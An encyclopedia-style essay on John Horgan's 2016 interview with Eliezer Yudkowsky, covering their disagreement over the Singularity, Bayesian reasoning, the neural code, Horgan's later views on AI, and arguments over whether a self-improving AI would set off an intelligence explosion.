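# John Horgan's 2016 Scientific American Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky

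## The interview and the two people in it

*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* is an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the American science journalist John Horgan published at the beginning of March 2016 on Cross-Check, his *Scientific American* blog. Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and human rationality, and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research charity in Berkeley, California. They disagreed about whether machines will one day become far more intelligent than people, and whether anyone should worry about it now. Horgan thought the idea was close to fantasy, while Yudkowsky thought it was likely and dangerous.

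Horgan and Yudkowsky did the interview by email, according to MIRI's *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016), a notice that Rob Bensinger posted on the institute's blog on 2 March. The exchange is lopsided, because Horgan asked twenty questions and printed one answer to each without replying. His own side of the argument appears in the wording of a few questions and in a short introduction, where he presents Yudkowsky as a smart person with a preposterous belief, like the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Readers who want the full case against Yudkowsky have to look in Horgan's other columns.

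### Horgan and Yudkowsky in 2016

Horgan was in his early sixties and had made his name by doubting large scientific promises. He has degrees in English and journalism from Columbia University, and on his website he cheerfully concedes his critics' point that he lacks scientific training. He was a staff writer at *Scientific American* from 1986 until 1997, when the magazine fired him in a dispute over his first book, *The End of Science* (1996). The book argued that pure science might be nearly over, meaning that researchers would make no more discoveries on the scale of evolution or quantum mechanics. It became a bestseller. The physicist Philip Anderson coined the word "Horganism" for excessive pessimism about science.

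By 2016 Horgan was teaching at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey and had been writing Cross-Check for six years. He had long criticized the idea of the Singularity. The further reading he listed under the interview includes "Artificial brains are imminent… not!" and "Can the Singularity Solve the Valentine's Day Dilemma?"

Yudkowsky was 36 at the time of the interview, going by the birth date on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He never attended college. On his website, he says he works outside the academic system and asks readers not to call him "Dr." He describes himself there as two writers who share a name. One writes about clear thinking, drawing on probability theory and the psychology of cognitive bias, and the other works on AI that could rewrite itself. He also disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different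 person with the same name.

Most of Yudkowsky's essays are on Less Wrong, a community blog. In *Bonus Questions* (2018), the producers of the podcast *Making Sense* introduced him partly by two works for a general audience: *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which collects the essays, and a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction whose hero reasons by the same methods. When Horgan asked what he tells people at parties, Yudkowsky replied that it depends on the party. He might say that he is a decision theorist, that he cofounded MIRI, or, at a different kind of party, that he writes fiction.

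### The conversation of 2008

Horgan and Yudkowsky had talked before, on Bloggingheads.tv in 2008. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2007), in *From blogger to blogginghead*, described the show as two people talking for an hour on a topic of their choice, each staring into a computer camera and speaking by telephone. Horgan and his colleague George Johnson had the Saturday slot. Yudkowsky wrote a post about his appearance with Horgan the same year, which is on the LessWrong Wiki's *2008 Articles* list.

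Horgan says the talk "didn't go well" because he mistook Yudkowsky for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil, an American inventor, had become the best-known proponent of the Singularity with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was not persuaded by the book, summarised its thesis in *The Singularity Is Far* as the claim that advances in AI, neuroscience and other fields would bring about the Singularity by about 2045. Assuming that Yudkowsky held similar views, Horgan brought up the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese AI programme of the 1980s that fell well short of its promises, and compared the Singularity to an apocalyptic religion.

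He was wrong about Yudkowsky, who had attacked Kurzweil on a public mailing list six years earlier in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2002). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested there that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky answered that Kurzweil cared only about predicting it, and that whenever they had spoken, Kurzweil had responded to the idea of influencing it with "blank incomprehension".

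Still, the mistake was easy to make. Yudkowsky's employer, MIRI, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, when its director told supporters about the new name in MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013). The institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, where Kurzweil was a star. When one enthusiast complained that critics gave Kurzweil too much attention, a blogger at The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, pointed to his book sales and to his treatment at the latest Summit, which suggested that even insiders thought he deserved a prominent place.

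### What the words mean

The term "singularity" has been loose from the start. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talks with John von Neumann about technology that seemed to be speeding towards an "essential singularity" in human history. Later writers tied the word to AI, and it now refers loosely to a future break in history caused by smarter-than-human intelligence. The term does not specify what causes the break, how fast it comes or whether people will welcome it.

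"Intelligence explosion" is a narrower term, coined by the statistician I. J. Good for the idea that an AI able to improve itself would set off a rapid chain of further improvements, each making the next easier to find. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is one way it could arise, but researchers might also develop it gradually. The term "superintelligence" also does not imply any particular date. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) called superintelligence the most important issue in AI because more powerful minds have bigger effects on the world, but added that being concerned about it did not mean he expected it soon.

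AI alignment is the problem of building an AI whose goals reliably match what its makers intend. Yudkowsky's older name for the goal was "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals are, and stay, good for humans. He used the term at least as early as 2001 in "Creating Friendly AI", which had a first version in April and a finished one in June, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The term was still in use when he debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, and MIRI's later book of the debate has chapters called "Friendly Teams" and "Friendliness Factors".

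In the 2016 interview Yudkowsky uses "AI alignment" twice and never uses "Friendly AI". The terms differ slightly in meaning. An aligned AI could do exactly what its makers intend and still be bad for everybody else if the makers are bad enough, and such an AI would by definition not be Friendly. Nothing in the interview depends on this difference, since the AI he fears there serves nobody's intentions.

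### Eleven differences from Kurzweil

Horgan avoided repeating his 2008 error by asking Yudkowsky directly how his vision of the Singularity differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky answered with eleven bullet points. In several, he denies that anyone can use Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when AI will arrive. One concerns neuroscience, and the other six are about what sort of event to expect and whether it would be welcome.

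Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge. Yudkowsky thought a merger was unlikely to produce the first superhuman intelligence. He joked that engineers had been building cars for a hundred years before they could start fitting horses with robotic exoskeletons, and that an ordinary car would outrun such a horse anyway. He meant that adding parts to an evolved body or brain without breaking what already works is harder than building a machine from scratch, so the pure machine will come first. The analogy doesn't establish how hard brain implants are, but the order matters because a pure machine would have no human part to supply human wishes.

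He was equally cool about "nano-info-bio convergence", the idea that nanotechnology, computing and biotechnology would flow together into a single wave of progress. He thought it neither probable nor inevitable, and for good measure neither well defined nor desirable. His answer to the next question, whether he had a shot at becoming a superintelligent cyborg, helps to explain the distaste. He replied with a rule of probability:

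P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A story that makes two claims can never be more probable than either claim alone, but people, including experts, often judge it to be. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. A separate group estimated the probability of the break in relations alone and gave a lower figure. The invasion made the story more vivid, which made it seem more likely.

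Adding details to a forecast quickly lowers the chance that it is true. If a forecast makes three independent claims and each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 34 per cent. So Yudkowsky, who did not even want to be a cyborg, asked why Horgan was adding that detail to the question.

On ordinary technological progress, Yudkowsky sounds more like Horgan than like Kurzweil. He thought the changes between 1930 and 1970 were bigger than those between 1970 and 2010, and he accepted that productivity was stagnating in developed countries. A few days later, a blogger going through the list in *yudkowsky disagreement with kurzweil* (2016) found the first claim debatable because people who lived through the later period had time to get used to its changes.

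Whoever is right about that, Yudkowsky's forecast depends on one threshold, the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. Stagnation in other technologies would not refute it. Kurzweil's forecast draws on accelerating change across many technologies, so a critic can weaken it by pointing out that airliners fly no faster than they did in 1970.

The sharpest break is over whether the outcome will be good. "I think outcomes are not good by default," Yudkowsky wrote. People could make them good, but only through hard work that the key actors might have no immediate incentive to do, and he thought it was false to tell the public that it was on course for wonderful times. He had made the same complaint in 2002. Prediction would be enough if a splendid future were certain, but if the future could go either way, a person who only predicts it neglects the more important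 work of making it good.

In his last entry, Yudkowsky wrote that "Singularity" had become a suitcase word, crammed with too many incompatible meanings, and that he had stopped using it. Outside this bullet point, the word never occurs in his answers, but it appears in Horgan's headline, the line beneath it, and three of the questions.

One of those three was whether Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, believed in the Singularity. She replied without seeing his answers, and her view was much the same. She said she would find the question as odd as being asked whether she "believed in" robotic trucking. She did not know what the first driverless fleet would look like or how long it would take to replace human drivers, but she confidently expected it to happen. If there were a doctrine called "robotruckism", with economic and social theories attached, she would hesitate to endorse it. Similarly, she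 confidently forecast an intelligence explosion, "if nothing really weird happens", but was less sure of the other ideas bundled into the term "Singularity".

This is hard to fault as a point about vocabulary, but it is weaker as support for her confidence. In 2016 driverless vehicles were already on test roads, whereas nobody had yet seen an AI improve itself in the strong sense, and her husband had just said that nobody knew where that threshold lay.

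### The other answers, and who noticed

Much of the interview has little to do with AI. Horgan asked what Yudkowsky would do as King of the World, and he answered mostly with economic policy. He wanted an unemployed person to be able to drive someone to work for five dollars and keep the money, without losing benefits, needing a licence or facing an audit. He would tax consumption and land instead of income and investment, replace minimum wages with wage subsidies (he calls them negative wage taxes), remove obstacles to building houses, cut copyright to 28 years, copy Singapore's health care and Estonia's online government, and replace committees with named, accountable individuals. He thought the goodwill from the resulting boom might help him with AI, for which he imagined a secluded research project on an island. He saw roughly zero hope of any of this happening. He said college had become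 mostly a positional good, which people buy to stay ahead of others, and that student loans had only raised its price. He thought humanity should say "Oops" about religion and move on. He writes fiction because it conveys experience, while nonfiction conveys knowledge. On immortality, he said that living more than a few trillion years would require physicists to be wrong about the fate of the universe, but that he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow.

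The interview's economics drew its warmest response, from the economist Scott Sumner. He reprinted long passages in *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a post on the blog TheMoneyIllusion whose first comments date from 13 March. Sumner wrote that the views of fifty top economists often appalled him, but that if there had to be a King of the World, he wished it were Yudkowsky. Sumner was not a neutral judge, since he is the best-known champion of NGDP targeting, one of the policies in the programme. Under that policy, central banks steer the total amount of spending in the economy.

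Horgan's readers were less enthusiastic. One objected to replacing committees with individual decision-makers, because a country might hope for Lee Kuan Yew, the founder of modern Singapore, and get Pol Pot. Another thought Yudkowsky's passage on AI risk came close to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should decide what a person does. This misreads Yudkowsky, who had said he thought the bad outcome was probable. Much of the thread then turned to Donald Trump and the price of oil.

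Beyond this, little was written about the interview at the time. Bensinger's notice is a few lines long. The blogger who went through the Kurzweil list called it "very spot on". People who followed AI were also watching AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go that month. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran posts in March on "AlphaGo and AI Progress" and "AlphaGo and AI Fears". Yudkowsky does not mention AlphaGo in his answers.

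The interview also did little to separate Yudkowsky's name from Kurzweil's. Horgan asked Scott Aaronson the same question, "Do you believe in the Singularity?", and a commenter on Aaronson's post *Me interviewed by John Horgan* wondered whether his answer had addressed the wrong sense of the word. The commenter suspected that most people reading it had never heard of Yudkowsky or I. J. Good and would take "Singularity" in Kurzweil's sense.

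## Horgan's case against the Singularity and Yudkowsky's reply about evidence

Horgan left most of his argument out of the interview because he had already made it elsewhere. In *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), a six-page article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he argued that people who expected minds and machines to merge had badly underrated the brain. He updated the article for Cross-Check in March 2016, soon after the interview, as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. He was 62, with a bad knee and a poor memory, and he admitted that part of him would love the Singularity to be near.

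### The neural code

The brain's nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Because spikes are all much alike, they can seem like operations in a computer. Horgan describes a calculation that Singularity enthusiasts like to make. If a brain has a quadrillion connections and each handles ten spikes a second, the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second, and some supercomputers were already faster than that.

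Horgan objects that nobody knows what the operations are doing. The neural code is the unknown set of rules by which brain activity becomes perception, memory and thought. Neuroscientists have several candidates, but he thinks all of them are seriously flawed.

The oldest is the rate code. In the 1930s the British neurobiologist Edgar Adrian isolated sensory neurons from frogs and eels, and found that a stronger stimulus made them fire faster, up to about 200 spikes a second. But a rate code ignores the timing of spikes. If 1 stands for a spike and 0 for a silence, 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing in a rate code, because each contains three spikes. A temporal code distinguishes them by their timing. With six time slots, a rate code has seven possible messages (from no spikes to six) and a temporal code has 64. Some neuroscientists suspect that temporal codes dominate in areas such as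 the prefrontal cortex, which helps to make decisions. Neurons there fire only once or twice a second, so a count over a tenth of a second would usually be zero.

In a population code, many neurons carry the message together. Gerald Edelman thought that groups of neurons representing "dog", "cat" and "weasel" compete until one of them matches what the eye is seeing. The theory never caught on, perhaps because of Edelman's jargon. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that neurons firing in step, 40 times a second, play a key role in consciousness. Koch later helped revive the much older idea that the brain might devote a single cell to a person's grandmother. He and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried found neurons in epilepsy patients that responded to pictures of particular people, including Bill Clinton and Sylvester Stallone. Koch told Horgan that there may be no universal code at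 all, since even hearing and smell seem to use different codes.

Knowing the codes might still not be enough to read a particular mind. The neurobiologist Steven Rose imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything happening in his brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. Rose thought the recording would not reveal what he felt unless scientists also knew his whole life story, because his response depended on past experiences such as nearly being run over by a bus as a child.

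This is a strong case against uploading, the hope of copying a person's mind into a computer. Copying somebody requires knowing which features of the brain make up that person, and in 2016 nobody did. Brain implants that improve memory or intelligence face a milder version of the same problem. But building a machine that isn't meant to copy a person or connect to one does not obviously require knowing the neural code. Horgan's argument was about implants and uploading, and he says near the start that most versions of the Singularity involve "bionic brain boosting".

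Only one part of Horgan's case bears directly on AI. Rose suspected that the brain also processes information through genes and hormones. If so, its computing power could be many orders of magnitude greater than the count of spikes suggests, and predictions of AI's arrival based on comparing chips with brains would be too early. Yudkowsky had already rejected that method.

Yudkowsky's rule of probability from the interview, that two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone, also limits what Horgan's argument can show. Psychologists call breaking this rule the conjunction fallacy. Besides the Polish invasion, Yudkowsky's answer to Horgan mentions a second result from the 1982 forecasting congress. One group gave a higher probability to a Californian earthquake causing a flood that killed over a thousand people than another group gave to such a flood happening anywhere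 in North America, from any cause. Each group saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two estimates can't both be right.

If "the Singularity" means superhuman AI together with implants and uploading, then Horgan's doubts about uploading make the Singularity improbable but barely change the probability of superhuman AI.

### Aeroplanes and birds

Horgan applied the objection to AI by asking Yudkowsky whether people could create superintelligences without knowing how their own brains work. Yudkowsky answered that they could, but only in the sense that they can make aeroplanes without knowing how a bird flies. An aircraft engineer doesn't need to be an expert on birds, but will probably learn in the course of the work how a wing pushes air down. Yudkowsky similarly expected people who understood machine intelligence to learn general principles of thinking, and said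 this was why he wrote about human rationality.

An analogy like this only shows that engineers can sometimes reproduce a natural ability without copying the animal. Horgan could have replied that thinking is much harder than flying. Later developments favour Yudkowsky, though. In *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (2023), Horgan summarised a talk by Erik Larson, a computer scientist who is sceptical about AI. Larson explained that engineers had stopped writing the rules of language into their programs and instead fed them masses of internet text, from which the programs built their own models of language. ChatGPT's makers did not need to crack the neural code to build it, and Larson admitted that it had cleared hurdles he had not expected anyone to clear soon.

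Today's AI systems descend partly from early researchers' attempts to imitate what they thought neurons did. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that a builder needs some high-level notion of how the natural version works, but it fits a little less well with his prediction that the first strong AIs would not use algorithms discovered through neuroscience.

### Forecasting by psychoanalysis

Horgan's other charge is that the Singularity is a religion. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, he called it a religious vision, borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that it was "the rapture for nerds", and said that a yearning for transcendence was understandable in a world with so many deadly problems. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quoted the passage when the article came out. Two years later, in *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan called the Singularity a cult. In the interview, he quoted his own description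 of it as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy and asked Yudkowsky why that description was wrong.

Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people" and added, "This never works." He argued that if somebody built an AI that could improve its own software, facts about algorithms would determine what happened next, and the hopes of the people who had predicted it would make no difference.

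Yudkowsky compared this with believing in goblins in the closet. He thinks the rational thing is to open the closet and look, while some people think it is rational to deny that there are goblins because the belief is childish and only stupid people hold it. A person who looks will believe in goblins only if there are some. Judging the belief by how foolish it sounds gives the same answer whether or not there are goblins, so that answer is not evidence about what is in the closet.

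Yudkowsky's argument rests on Bayes's theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after the evidence.

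Yudkowsky's example is the Book of Mormon. Mormons are told that they will know the book is true when they feel a burning sensation in their hearts. He sets the prior odds at one to a billion and asks how likely people are to feel the sensation if the book is false but somebody has told them to expect it. He gives no figure, but suppose that the sensation is ten times as likely if the book is true:

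(1 : 1,000,000,000) × 10 = 1 : 100,000,000

The odds have improved tenfold but are still a hundred million to one against. To make them even, the sensation would have to be a billion times as likely if the book were true as if it were false, and suggestion causes such feelings far too often for that. Nine independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 10, would also make the odds even. Reports of the sensation from nine Mormons would not be independent, because the same suggestion could explain all nine.

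The same calculation applies to Horgan's charge of escapism. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4), then learns that some believers are escapists. Almost any exciting idea attracts a few escapists, whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Even if the ratio were 0.95, the probability would only fall from 20 per cent to about 19 per cent.

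John Messerly made the same point without the arithmetic in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* (2016), writing that things people want to be true can turn out to be true. He also noted that Horgan's article accepts that cracking the neural code could make uploading possible, while no one can point to a similar way of making it possible to talk to the dead.

But "never works" is too strong. Most people can't judge the algorithms and have to rely on experts, whose motives affect how much weight their forecasts deserve. Suppose the same person, who starts at 20 per cent, hears a group of experts forecast an intelligence explosion. If the experts are disinterested, they might be three times as likely to make this forecast when it is true as when it is false, which would raise the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43 per cent. If they badly want it to happen, they might make the forecast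 almost regardless of whether it is true. The ratio might then be only 1.2, which would give about 23 per cent. Learning about the experts' motives should therefore lower this person's estimate from 43 per cent to 23, but not below the original 20.

Yudkowsky reasons this way himself earlier in the interview. When asked whether college is overrated, he says it would be very surprising if it were underrated, given the social pressure to praise it. He is reasonably using people's motives to judge whether their praise can be trusted.

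Horgan's charge therefore has some force against a reader who believes in the Singularity because clever people in California do, but less against Yudkowsky. A yearning for heaven might explain why Kurzweil expects to live forever, but it is an odd explanation for the beliefs of someone who expects the machines to kill everybody. A critic could suggest other motives, such as self-importance or the need to raise money, and would then have to discount Yudkowsky's testimony for those instead. The neural code argument is about brains, so believers' motives don't affect its strength.

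### Horgan's doubts about Bayes

Two months before the interview, Horgan set out his reservations about Bayes's theorem in *Bayes's Theorem: What's the Big Deal?* on Cross-Check. Some of his students had been recommending the theorem as an almost magical guide to life. BillK (2016), in *A guide to Bayes Theorem*, forwarded the column to a mailing list the day it appeared, 4 January, and quoted Horgan's lesson from cancer tests, to beware of false positives. If one person in a hundred has a cancer and the test is wrong one time in a hundred, half the people who test positive are healthy.

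Horgan accepted this use of the theorem but worried that it could also promote superstition and pseudoscience. The Book of Mormon example shows how this could happen. A convert who starts at ten to one in favour of the book and feels the burning sensation, with the same ratio of 10, ends at a hundred to one in favour. The convert's calculation is correct, but Bayes's theorem only determines how far to move from a prior, so a person with a bad prior and a generous view of the evidence can use it to become more confident in nonsense. Yudkowsky would agree that the prior has to be good, but his example persuades only people who already think the book very improbable.

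The column had a mixed reception. The Reasoner's *Getting to the bottom of Bayes…* (2016) accused it of "splendid shallowness". In *Horgan on Bayes*, a blogger at the University of Richmond found the explanation not bad at first, and noted that Horgan had got much of it from an essay by Yudkowsky. In *Bayes' Theorem and Bullshit* (2024), Horgan recalled dismissing the theorem as a fad and then finding it in physics, neuroscience, medicine and AI.

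Horgan also wrote a column called "Are Brains Bayesian?", and in the interview he asked whether the Bayesian-brain hypothesis impressed Yudkowsky. According to this hypothesis, the brain perceives and decides by combining its expectations with new signals, roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Yudkowsky thought people in the debate were talking past each other. He compared their question, whether the brain is Bayesian, to asking if a Carnot heat engine powers a Honda Accord.

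Yudkowsky regards Bayes's theorem as a law that applies to reasoning much as the theory of the Carnot engine applies to real engines. A Carnot engine is an idealised engine that physicists use to work out the most work any engine could get out of its heat. A Honda doesn't contain one, but it still needs fuel and gives off waste heat. Similarly, in his view, anyone whose beliefs are reliably accurate must have had good enough priors and strong enough evidence, even if no part of their brain represents a probability. His guess about whether the brain is literally a Bayesian engine was "Heck, no", and he expected a few Bayesian parts among a lot of improvised ones.

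Distinguishing the loose sense of "Bayesian" from the literal one clears up a confusion, but it also makes the claim less interesting to a neuroscientist. If any brain that can recognise an apple counts as Bayesian in the loose sense, no experiment on brains could show otherwise. The literal hypothesis is the one worth testing, and Yudkowsky was very doubtful of it.

### Horgan on AI since 2016

Horgan made his most sweeping prediction about AI in December 2020. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, he concluded that machines would never equal human intelligence, let alone surpass it, and called this "my guess, and my hope." He had reasons to be wary. In 1984 he had edited an article by Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist who expected machines to soon take over the work of lawyers, doctors and financiers. When Horgan tracked him down in the 1990s to ask about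 that prediction, Hayes-Roth laughed and told him he had a mean streak. By 2020 Horgan could also point to a review in which only 15 per cent of AI studies had shared their code.

Horgan's guess is also something he hopes for, and he had accused the Singularity's believers of the same thing. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Horgan's hope should not count against the guess itself, but it is a reason to give his word for it less weight.

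After ChatGPT came out two years later, Horgan softened his position somewhat. In *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* (2023) he returned to his 1993 article "The Death of Proof", which had asked whether the great mathematicians of the next century would be made of silicon. He now thought it "pretty clear" that machines were already replacing human mathematicians. He imagined mathematics as a car factory where robots do the heavy lifting, a few technicians watch them, and the owners get richer. But he doubted that the robots would understand anything, citing John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a manual, without knowing a word of the language. In the talk that Horgan summarised that October, Larson said ChatGPT was probably a dead end for general intelligence because it had no common-sense model of the world.

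Horgan's columns since then have been more hostile to the AI industry and less concerned with what the machines can't do. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (2026), he sided with the linguist Emily Bender, who regards talk of AI doom as another form of hype. He also compared the heads of AI companies to mobsters offering protection from a threat they had created. He is again arguing from motive, this time greed rather than yearning, and the argument has the same limit, because an executive may have a reason to exaggerate the danger whether or not it is real.

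By July Horgan was learning the mathematics behind machine learning and enjoying it more than he wanted to. In *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It* (2026) he reported that ChatGPT had helped his son fix a dump truck. He still dismissed superintelligent robots that destroy humanity as science fiction, and said he feared that rich and powerful people would use AI to become richer and more powerful. His website lists an October 2026 column called "Does AI Get Horny?", published ten years after he asked Yudkowsky whether superintelligences would have anything like sexual desire.

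AI's results in mathematics are strong evidence against the "never" in Horgan's 2020 prediction. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and have helped people solve long-standing problems. The medals put these systems level with some of the world's most gifted young mathematicians, at least on contest problems.

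Horgan could still defend his position for intelligence as a whole. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for decisions about a marriage or foreign policy. But the neural code, however mysterious it may be, did not prevent the gold medals, and this makes it harder to treat ignorance of the code as an obstacle to building clever machines.

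Machines that prove theorems don't weaken Horgan's case against uploading, because they don't help anyone copy a brain. They don't answer the Chinese room argument either, because a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the last, not that the machine that wrote the steps understood them. Horgan thinks nobody can settle whether an AI is conscious, because he can't even be sure that other people are.

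His 2023 forecast has proved more accurate than his 2020 one, since machines now do some of the difficult work in mathematics. In *The "Horgan Surface" and "The Death of Proof"*, a July 2024 column, he worried that artificial mathematicians might write proofs beyond human comprehension. He took comfort that people were still discovering new mathematical objects, such as the Horgan surface of the title.

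## Whether self-improving AI would explode or fizzle

Yudkowsky described an AI that can do the work people do in making it smarter, and asked what happens once it starts. Suppose it finds an improvement of a certain size, which makes it slightly smarter, and it then finds another improvement k times as large, and so on. If k is above 1 over a long enough range, the gains cascade into superintelligence, which is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The process fizzles if k is below 1, if k exceeds 1 only for short stretches, or if superintelligence is impossible.

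With a first gain of 1, the total after n rounds is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1)

| k | Total after 20 rounds | Total after unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 186.7 | no limit |

At k = 0.8 the total never passes 5, while at k = 1.2 it passes 186 after 20 rounds. A fizzle can still produce a large total. At k = 0.95 each gain is smaller than the one before, but the total climbs towards 20. If the first gain were worth a year of ordinary AI progress, this fizzle would eventually deliver nearly 20 years' worth.

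The model also leaves out time. Twenty rounds take less than five months if each lasts a week, but twenty years if each lasts a year. If k is 1.2 but each round also takes 1.2 times as long as the last, perhaps because the remaining improvements need longer experiments, the gain per month never rises. The value of k also depends on the units used. An AI that gets 20 per cent better every round has a k of 1.2 if gains are measured in raw performance and 1 if they are measured as percentages. Since there is no agreed unit of intelligence, k is more useful for stating the disagreement than for measurement.

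### Chess, evolution and von Neumann's head

Nobody in 2016 could run the experiment, so Yudkowsky asked what else would be true in a world where self-improvement fizzled.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that humans can raise AI only to the human level because they are only human themselves. If that were true, he said, chess programs should have hit diminishing returns once they passed the best players, and they didn't. By the same reasoning, natural selection, which has no intelligence, couldn't have produced people, and Einstein's mother "must have been one heck of a physicist". These examples do show that there is no ceiling at the human level. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, built in 2017, is an even better example. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, it learned Go by playing itself millions of times, without seeing any human games, and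 defeated the versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players.

Chess is weaker evidence about k. A program that looks one move further ahead has to examine several times as many positions, so steady gains from deeper search need exponentially more computing. Programmers could afford this because chips kept getting exponentially cheaper, and they also found better algorithms. Yudkowsky's claim that returns didn't diminish is plausible if one plots playing strength against years but doubtful if one plots it against computing power, which is the relevant comparison for an AI limited to the chips it has. Chess programs also never used their skill at chess to write better chess programs, so one improvement didn't help produce the next.

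Other people think that smarter algorithms take more and more tweaking and that humans are near the limit. Yudkowsky answered with population genetics. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear by chance while they are still rare. A mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more surviving offspring has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, and one with a hundredth of that benefit has about a hundredth of that chance. The mutations that improved the human brain must therefore have given a reasonably large advantage, so the returns can't have fallen to almost nothing between ape and human.

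But evolution selects for offspring, not intelligence. A tiny gain in cunning may lead to many more offspring if it is enough to outwit the neighbours. The surviving mutations also don't show how many others failed, and a self-improving AI would have to spend resources on its own failed attempts.

Yudkowsky added that hominids "definitely didn't need exponentially vaster brains than chimpanzees". A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have accomplished far more than chimpanzees. Much of that difference comes from language, though, which lets each generation keep what earlier ones learned. A modest gain in brainpower may have had such a large effect because it made culture possible, and an AI trained on the internet already has most of human culture.

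Yudkowsky's last biological example was John von Neumann, whose head was not exponentially larger than anyone else's. His example shows that a brain of ordinary size can do far more than most do. But it doesn't show how much smarter than him a mind could be or, since he was a rare accident among billions of people, how hard it would be to design such a brain on purpose.

### Slow, hot neurons

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the brain's hardware is slow and inefficient. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gives off about a million times the minimum heat that physics allows for an irreversible one-bit operation.

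The heat figure is about right if the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second, a count Horgan had criticised. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so each operation would use 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about 700,000 times the physical minimum at room temperature. If Steven Rose is right that the brain also computes with genes and hormones, it does more computing for the same heat and wastes less.

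"Why think the brain's software is closer to optimal than the hardware?" Yudkowsky asked. One reason is that evolution was limited to proteins and salt water, and no series of mutations leads from an axon to a copper wire, but it was freer to rearrange the connections between neurons. Slow neurons may even have made good software necessary, because a brain that recognises a face in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. The brain also still seems better than AI at learning from little material. Today's leading models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount.

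Room for better hardware does not imply room for better software. Yudkowsky's argument may not depend on better software, since a human-level mind on much faster hardware could do years of thinking in a day. It would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

Yudkowsky's best argument is his passing remark that human intelligence is about the minimum needed to build a computer. If less were enough, a less intelligent species would have built one first. The first species to cross a threshold is probably only just over it, so it would be a strange coincidence if it were also near the upper limit of intelligence. This is a good reason to think that much smarter minds are possible, but it doesn't show how quickly one such mind could build another.

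### Hanson's tools

Robin Hanson could accept all of that and still doubt the explosion. In November 2008, during his blog debate with Yudkowsky (collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013), he imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson wrote that tools have always helped people make better tools, and that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

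Hanson's test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AI minds could do without those insights.

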